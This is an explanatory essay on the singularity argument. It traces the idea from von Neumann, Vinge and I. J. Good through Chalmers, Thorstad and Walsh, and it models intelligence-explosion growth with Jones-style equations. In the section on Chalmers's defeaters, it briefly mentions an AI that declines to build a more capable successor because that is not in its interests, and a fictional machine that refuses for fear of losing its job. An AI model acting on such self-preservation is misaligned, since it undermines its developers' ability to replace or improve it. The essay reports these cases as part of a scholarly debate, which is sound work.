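# The singularity argument: whether human-level AI would end the era of human-paced progress

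## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines take over the work of inventing better machines, and progress becomes too fast for humans to keep up with. The usual argument for it starts from human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled human, including AI research. Such a system could help design its successor, which would be a better designer, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If each round adds enough to the next, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which AI rises rapidly from about human level to superintelligence, far surpassing the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

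People have used "singularity" for several ideas, some of them incompatible. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, calls the usage inconsistent and says that researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have mostly stopped using the word. Company executives and journalists still use it, so it helps to know where it came from.

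### From von Neumann to Vinge

In physics, a singularity is a point, such as the centre of a black hole, where quantities like density become infinite and stop being meaningful. The first known use of the word for human history is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. His one-sentence account does not mention thinking machines or make clear which of the two men proposed the idea.

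Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its modern meaning, first in a short magazine piece in 1983 and then at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He read von Neumann as still having ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches. He saw four routes to such intelligence: intelligent computers, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His account of the runaway drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at design would design even better machines.

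Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates to avoid a criticism made by the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. They apply only to the arrival of such an intelligence, though he expected the upheaval to follow soon after.

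Vinge was also fairly explicit about how he could be wrong. A minority of specialists at the time suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the machines of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The world would have very powerful computers but no runaway progress.

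### Three schools under one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so much that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself. On this view, the coming decades will bring more change than past ones did, although people expect about the same amount. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely.

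Yudkowsky named the event horizon school after the boundary of a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross, and listed Vinge as its advocate. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology that improves on those brains will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is an analogy with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing as well as it does.

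Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reaches superintelligence before hitting physical limits.

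The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong ones tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim because it depends on predicting what smarter minds will do, which is supposedly impossible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because the curve reflects the pace of human engineers and should steepen once faster minds do the engineering. The strong event horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The explosion claim is a prediction about what smarter minds will do and how quickly, which absolute unpredictability would rule out.

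Evidence for one school does not automatically support another. A smooth trend in computing power supports Kurzweil's method of forecasting, but it is not evidence of a chain reaction.

The same confusion returned in 2026. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Shivam reported that month in *AI singularity explained* that other executives used the word to mean other things, and that several academics objected. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge to an audience at the International Monetary Fund and told them that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, went on to describe AI speeding up science as a whole until people struggle to keep pace. Much of this large claim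 may be right, but it is closer to the core claim of accelerating change than to a chain reaction.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model has helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for decades, and AI systems write most of Anthropic's code, as Shivam reports. AI systems help build their own successors, but they do not yet do all of that work without people.

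### The strong claim and its three parts

The strong singularity claim, the version with the most at stake, is that an intelligence explosion will last long enough to break human history in two and make progress at the human pace insignificant. The philosopher Thorstad rejects this claim in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), but he states it more carefully than many of its supporters do. He borrows a scheme from the 2012 essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, in which a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, a prediction that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a prediction that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. The collection's opening chapter, by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, describes the outcome as "an event or phase" that radically changes civilisation, so the break need not happen overnight.

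A person can accept part of the singularity claim and reject the rest. According to *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge, but denies that this would be a break from the past. He argues that on a cosmic scale it would matter no more than the earlier appearances of complex systems.

Researchers have proposed various quantities to measure, including computing power per dollar and economic output. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of AI systems, since this is what Good's argument is about. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the notion makes sense and that machines may come close to human level. But intelligence has no agreed unit, and "a thousand times more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what to measure. Most recent models instead track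 the efficiency of AI software, which researchers can at least estimate. This leaves open how much a gain in efficiency adds to what a system can do.

The second part, accelerating growth, depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose some quantity stands at 1 today and at 2 ten years from now. Four common types of growth fit those two facts:

| Type of growth | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 40 |
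|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 16 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | no value |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here a tenth of a unit, so the percentage gain shrinks as the total rises. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, here about 7%, so the quantity doubles every ten years. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage gain rises over time. The first doubling takes ten years, the next five, and the next two and a half, and the curve reaches infinity at year 20, which is why the table has no entry for year 40. Logistic growth starts much like exponential growth, then slows as it nears a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

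Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising without bound, and singular if the quantity would also reach infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does. The strong claim does not require belief in a literal infinity. An infinite value is a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real, and what matters is how far the quantity grows before that happens.

Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because each year's addition is larger than the last, but its percentage rate is constant. Thorstad points out that it is often too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, which would transform the world but leave people time to react. Most authors therefore assume faster growth. In a hyperbolic model that Thorstad cites from the philosopher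 Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The growth also has to last, and the accelerating growth of the human population did not. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at supporting further growth, a loop similar to the one in the singularity argument. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation did better than many demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind the curve only around 1993. By then the loop had broken because, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, families had fewer children when more of them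 survived. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

A supporter of the singularity argument can fairly reply that AI has no obvious counterpart to parents who choose to have only two children, and that companies that profit from faster research have a strong incentive to reinvest. The population case does not show that AI progress will flatten, but it does show that a hyperbola can match the data for decades after it is published and then fail. A good fit to past data is therefore not enough on its own to establish the strong claim.

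The growth must continue long enough to cause a break in history. Thorstad collects several supporters' estimates of how far beyond human intelligence it would have to go. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system that matched a good scientist and then got somewhat better each year would be very important, but it would not meet either standard.

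### The steps of the argument

To get from human-level AI to a break of that size, a supporter has to establish five things.

1. Human-level AI is enough to start the process. A machine that merely equals a skilled researcher must be able to begin building better machines, with no further ingredient that only humans can provide.
2. Returns to research do not fade. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each gain in the machines' ability has to outweigh the greater difficulty of the problems that remain.
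3. The rounds get shorter. If every new generation takes a year to build and brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential and never becomes hyperbolic.
4. No limit bites early. Computing power, slow experiments and the laws of physics will cap the process somewhere, and the cap has to lie far above human level.
5. Human progress is swamped. The machines' contribution has to dwarf the human one across most of what matters to people, and not just in AI software.

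The strong claim fails if any one of these is false, but the outcome depends on which one. A low ceiling would produce a burst of progress and then a plateau. If every round of improvement took the same amount of time, progress could still make the world unrecognisable within a few decades.

A long chain of steps can also be unlikely even when each step is likely. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33%. Supporters can reply that 80% may be too low for the later steps, because machines good enough to keep returns high would probably also find ways to shorten the rounds. That reply has some force, but only if there is already a good case for the earlier steps.

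The event horizon claim is separate from this chain. It could be true of a superintelligence that took a century to arrive, and people could foresee some consequences of an explosion that took place within a year.

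## Why human-level AI is taken as the threshold

The singularity argument begins with the claim that a machine no more capable than a skilled human could start runaway progress. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, first made the case for this in the 1960s.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He then reasoned in three steps:

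1. Designing machines is one of those activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

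The first two steps follow from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual work also beats them at engineering. The third step needs further argument. If people build a machine that can design something better than anything people can design, it can design something better than itself, because people designed it. This shows that one round of improvement is possible. An explosion needs many rounds, with gains that do not dwindle, and Good did not argue that this would happen.

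Good's argument also starts well above human level, and he connected it to human-level machines with a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody should bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money.

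Good (1962) explained this reasoning more clearly in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, he wrote, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine baby would cost many times more than the lizard, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a few per cent more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In a note, Good suggested that human heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine. He also raised the possibility that a brain with too many neurons becomes impossible to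 organise.

The original case for a threshold at human level was an estimate of cost, for which Good offered no calculation. Later writers lowered the starting point. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) have the explosion start from human-level AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers ultraintelligence sufficient to start an explosion but far more than is necessary, and he treats the minimum as very uncertain.

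### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence. The argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
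3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is slower than most talk of a singularity.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

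The extension premise relies on what David Chalmers calls an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because carrying it out better does not make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

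Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects to this last point. Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that there would be a runaway. He asks why the algorithm should be easy to improve, when learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task that no amount of tuning gets them past. Since then, developers have kept enlarging and revising the same family of neural networks, and the results have kept improving, which favours Chalmers. His argument also needs only a small extension at this stage, enough to get from an average human to slightly above the best.

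In Chalmers's extension premise, people can still improve the method themselves. An average human cannot do AI research, so a machine that only just met his definition of "AI" could not start the loop on its own. Machines have to take over the work only in the amplification premise, which starts from AI+. Human level matters to Chalmers because he thinks it is a short step from there to AI+.

The amplification premise restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Chalmers assumes that if one system in the series is more able than another, the best system it can build is better than the best the other can build by at least the same ratio. This assumption is the proportionality thesis. Suppose people build a machine δ times as able as themselves, where δ is greater than 1. The thesis implies that the machine can build something at least δ times as able as anything people can build,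 and therefore at least δ times as able as itself. After n rounds, ability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If each round adds 10%, ability reaches a hundred times the human level in 49 rounds.

Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability rather than general intelligence. Programming ability might grow in this way and improve other abilities too. He also accepts that the loop could in principle start below human level, in a system that was poor at most things but able to improve itself. This possibility is relevant to real AI systems because their abilities are uneven.

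Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others, which Chalmers considers the most likely kind, are motivational. People may choose not to build AI+, governments may prevent it, or an AI+ may decide that a more capable successor is not in its interests. Good had already considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment.

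The qualification makes Chalmers's conclusion easier to accept but less informative. Since a shortage of resources counts as a defeater, someone who expects a lack of energy or money to halt the process early can still accept the conclusion. He argues separately that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+.

### Testing the proportionality thesis

The argument depends most on the proportionality thesis. If it is false, gains can shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase in intelligence that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence can then keep increasing forever without rising more than about 21% above its starting point.

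His evidence for the thesis is brief. He writes that even among humans, relatively small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad has two objections. The first is that the example covers only a single, early moment. Even a sceptic would expect large gains in the first years of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries or run short of resources. The second is that the example equates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence does not translate directly into design. Restating the example entirely in terms of design ability does not work either, because Turing's machines could not design anything,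 and his achievement is a reason to think that the gap between him and an average person was large.

The first objection slightly overstates what Chalmers needs, because he restricts the thesis to a limited number of rounds, such as a hundred. But one success from the 1930s and 1940s is hardly evidence about the tenth round, let alone the fortieth, and it would be hard to find any single historical case that was.

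Walsh's related objection, which he calls the meta-intelligence argument, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition by 2016, but recognising speech did nothing to improve deep learning, and people made every advance in the algorithms. Humans are not good at improving their own intelligence either. Average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century, and raising one's own score is as hard as ever. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a system superior to humans in every domain would also be superior at AI research. He still calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, because nobody knows how far intelligence can be improved.

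Yampolskiy's reply is true by definition, as Good's second step was. A human-level AI, in the sense that matters here, can do AI research, so Walsh's objection cannot show that it would be unable to start improving AI. The objection does show that excellent results in other fields are weak evidence that a system can do AI research. Walsh's example is also out of date, since AI systems now help to build their successors.

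In 2012, twelve years before Thorstad's paper, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum improvement in every round, which rules out such a series. This is correct but, as Chalmers acknowledged, it leaves open whether real systems would achieve the minimum. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue, and found it mildly disappointing that none of the commentators had focused on it. He had no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible, but he thought evolution was very unlikely to have come close to the best possible mind.

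He also passed on a parody that a teacher suggested to him at a discussion in Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This is implausible because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the brain limits what any pupil can learn. A supporter could reply that machine designers can change the brain as well as the lesson. That is a real difference, but the parody shows that Good's wording cannot establish an explosion without evidence about how much each improvement helps produce the next.

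Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about those returns too. Walsh notes that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, a system can improve itself forever without getting past double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that some series of shrinking gains, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, eventually exceed any number. This is true, but the series grows extremely slowly. If the first round added a tenth of the human level and later rounds followed this pattern, reaching twice the human level would take 12,367 rounds. Yampolskiy's other reply, that a better system may also find better improvements, is more useful to a supporter because the gains then need not shrink at all. Only measurements of actual research can settle which of them is right.

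### From apes to civilisation

Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about returns. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks that most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms in the brain. The change was modest and quick by evolutionary standards, yet only humans have built cities and computers.

Yudkowsky argues from the pace of human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. These changes came about through random mutation and recombination, without foresight. He sees no reason why the difficulty should suddenly rise sharply just past the human level.

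Yudkowsky supposes that the mind being improved also does the improving. Natural selection acted on human ancestors from outside, with fairly steady pressure, whereas a machine that redesigns itself would get better at doing so as it improves. He therefore expects each such machine either to get stuck, because it is too weak to make significant improvements, or to start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

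The fossil record is weak evidence for claims this strong. Yudkowsky calls the *Homo erectus* comparison heavily oversimplified, though he thinks a fuller analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. If so, later improvements may have required more selection pressure than earlier ones even though they took no longer. In their commentary on Chalmers, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also raised an observation selection effect. Intelligent life can only find itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was, so its own existence is weak evidence of how hard the process is. Chalmers accepted that this and other doubts reduce evolution to a secondary role in his case for the equivalence premise.

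A different reply is that civilisation came mostly from accumulated culture. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years but have farmed for only about 12,000. Brains changed little between the first farmers and the first programmers, while the stock of knowledge that people inherited grew. On this view, human ancestors crossed a threshold once, when they became able to pass on and build up what they had learned, and civilisation followed. A machine slightly more intelligent than a human would have no second threshold of this kind to cross, so it would be useful in the way a slightly more intelligent person is, but would not found a new civilisation.

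Yudkowsky recognises this one-time gain as a rival explanation and partly answers it. Farming, science and computers all brought gains, but none let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their brains' algorithms. An AI could use its gains to make itself larger and faster and to rewrite its own algorithms. That would be new, whether civilisation owes more to brains or to culture. But this shows only that the feedback loop could exist. The comparison with apes was supposed to show that its returns are large, and it cannot do so if culture explains most of the gap between humans and apes.

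### One researcher becomes many

A more modest argument for a threshold at human level relies on copying rather than a leap in intelligence. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years. Once a program can do the same job, anyone with a spare computer can run a second copy of it. Yampolskiy lists ease of copying among the advantages that may let AI improve itself, along with the ability to work without breaks and edit its own code.

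In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson imagined billions of machine minds at work. He expected human-level intelligence to be enough for a break in economic growth more dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Chalmers falls back on the number of machines in case algorithms turn out to have little room for improvement. He asks readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Most of that advantage comes from speed, which is a separate route to an intelligence explosion, but a large population of machines would contribute too.

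Copying also explains why the threshold should lie near the level of a human researcher. While a machine can do only part of a researcher's job, people have to do the rest, and the supply of people is limited. Once a machine can do the whole job, the number of researchers depends on how many computers are available.

Research output does not always grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Yudkowsky describes, without endorsing it, a sceptical scenario in which a million copies of John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one. If output followed the logarithm of the number of researchers, going from ten to a million would increase it only sixfold. Copies of one system also know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks machines would combine their efforts better than people do, and mentions the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat the World,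 a large crowd that chose its moves together. Good had similarly argued in 1962 that human committees have to communicate through slow speech, while machines could be connected so closely that it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or several.

### Whether human level is a special point

Walsh doubts that human intelligence is a tipping point. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin showed that humans differ little from apes. Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special either. He also asks whether the threshold is the intelligence of the average person or of the most intelligent person who ever lived. Supporters answer that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that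 can start runaway self-improvement, and even a superhuman machine might be unable to start it.

Yampolskiy defends the threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, which says, roughly, that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same things as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Human-level intelligence would then belong to a special class. But an old desktop computer with unlimited memory belongs to the same class, and it cannot do AI research. The thesis concerns what is computable in principle, while designing AI depends on what a system can work out in a reasonable time. Yampolskiy's earlier work, which he quotes in the same paper, is closer to Walsh's view. It says that even human level may be too low, since people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

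Walsh's "fast thinking dog" argument is that speed alone is not enough, since a dog is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. Yampolskiy replies that a dog might learn to play a decent game with thousands of years of training, and that nobody can know until someone runs the experiment on a simulated dog. *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* gives a better answer: AI may also develop more powerful ways of representing problems, and so surpass humans in the quality of its thinking. The dog is also a poor model for human-level AI, because a system that can already do research is more like a scientist, and a scientist who thinks faster gets more done.

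Walsh's two remaining objections are that physical laws will constrain any machine and that some problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Yampolskiy answers that the physical limits may be far beyond anything humans would notice, and that a system does not need to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent. Neither objection has much to do with the human level in particular. Walsh sees no reason to think humans are close to the limits of intelligence, but also little reason to think the limits are far above them.

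He also allows that some level of intelligence could be a tipping point, even if the human level is not. Yudkowsky's description of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how a tipping point can come at an otherwise unremarkable level, although he says he does not intend it as an argument by analogy. The physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that the pile of uranium and graphite would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. The 57th layer was made of the same materials as the 56th, but adding it would raise the average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron above one.

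A threshold for AI could be equally ordinary. People currently do the research that improves AI, so the relevant level is the one at which AI can replace them. Walsh asks which human sets the level. On this account it is a competent AI researcher, who is well above the average person at this work but need not be a genius. His doubt about whether the runaway would follow remains, because replacing the researchers guarantees only that the work can continue without them.

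## The growth law behind runaway progress

Once machines do the research on AI, the pace of progress depends on how much each gain in their ability speeds up the next one. Most models describe this with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^m

A is the capability of AI on a chosen measure, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent m sets how strongly the rate depends on capability. If m is 0, more capable machines make progress no faster than less capable ones. If m is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and if m is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

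### What the exponent decides

Suppose that A and k are both 1 at the start, so that capability begins to rise at the same rate whatever the exponent. The time needed for a given gain is then:

| Exponent m | Twofold | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 999 | 999,999 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.37 | 1.94 | 1.998 |

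The first doubling takes a similar time in every row. A thousandfold gain takes about 61 units of time at m = 0.5, 6.9 at m = 1 and 1.94 at m = 1.5. At m = 1.5, A passes every finite value before time 2.

The difference comes from the percentage growth rate, kA^(m−1), which is constant only if m = 1. At m = 1.5 the rate rises with A, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings occur within two units of time. At m = 0.5 each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, so A keeps growing but falls further and further behind an exponential.

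If the exponent m is barely above 1, A takes a long time to diverge. When A starts out growing at a rate g, it diverges after 1/((m − 1)g). If software starts out doubling every 4.5 months, g is about 0.154 per month, and the divergence comes after 17 months if m is 1.39, about five and a half years if m is 1.1, and 54 years if m is 1.01. With m at 1.01, the first thousandfold gain comes only about 3% sooner than it would under plain exponential growth.

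The equation is also only one convenient family of growth curves. When dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that this is not true in general. If dA/dt equals A times the logarithm of A, the percentage growth rate rises without bound, but A is finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same formula to a power above 1, because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

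Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never diverge. A forecaster who fitted kA^m to the first few months would wrongly predict that capability would become infinite on a particular date. Ord concludes that, without an assumption about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a divergence.

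### Deriving the exponent from research

The usual argument for a particular value of m starts from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A was originally the level of technology. In models of AI it is usually the efficiency of software, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power.
- L is the amount of research labour.
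- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones expected a lower value, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate.

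With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 because β is positive, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI provides another source of researchers. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance, puts the number of people working on frontier AI research in the thousands. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is

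L = CA

where C is the computing power devoted to research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with CA in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, δC^λ is also constant and corresponds to k, so the exponent is m = 1 + λ − β. More efficient software increases the research workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which subtracts β.

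The exponent is above 1 if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 give m = 1.3 and r = 1.6. If the two values change places, m is 0.7 and r is about 0.63. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent itself, which makes his formulas easy to confuse with those of other authors.)

In Jones's equation, if research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows at that rate multiplied by the ratio r. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore brings r doublings of efficiency. When AI does the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, the larger workforce produces more than one further doubling, and growth accelerates, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If r is below 1, each gain in efficiency leads to a smaller one, so progress continues but its percentage rate falls.

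*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, values from the working paper that GovAI summarises. These make both r and m about 1.39 and, with an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, produce the 17-month divergence above. Li and colleagues do not offer this as a forecast. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is at most 1, as Jones assumed, the exponent must be below 2, and it exceeds 1 only if ideas become harder to find fairly slowly.

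Real research progresses through separate discoveries at irregular times, so Li and colleagues also built a version with random discoveries. The threshold is the same, so growth is certain to diverge if r is above 1 and never diverges otherwise. But the date becomes much less certain. If each discovery doubles capability, 90% of the simulated explosions occur between about 10 and 32 months after the start. The range is much narrower if there are many small discoveries.

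Holding C constant isolates the effect of better software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating. AI may also design better chips and help manufacture more of them, which would raise C. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop is enough by itself to sustain acceleration, and about an 80% chance that the chip production loop is. The equation also leaves out researchers' experiments, which compete with the researchers for the same chips.

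Feedback loops that are too weak to cause explosive growth on their own can cause it together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many research sectors that improve one another, in an economy that spends part of its output on further research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops exceeds the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth diverge within six years. So an r below 1 for software alone would not rule out an explosion across the wider economy, though that explosion would have to involve factories and power plants as well as code.

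### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a simpler growth law, which does not depend on Jones's equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence therefore rises quickly when a lot of good design effort goes into a system that is easy to improve.

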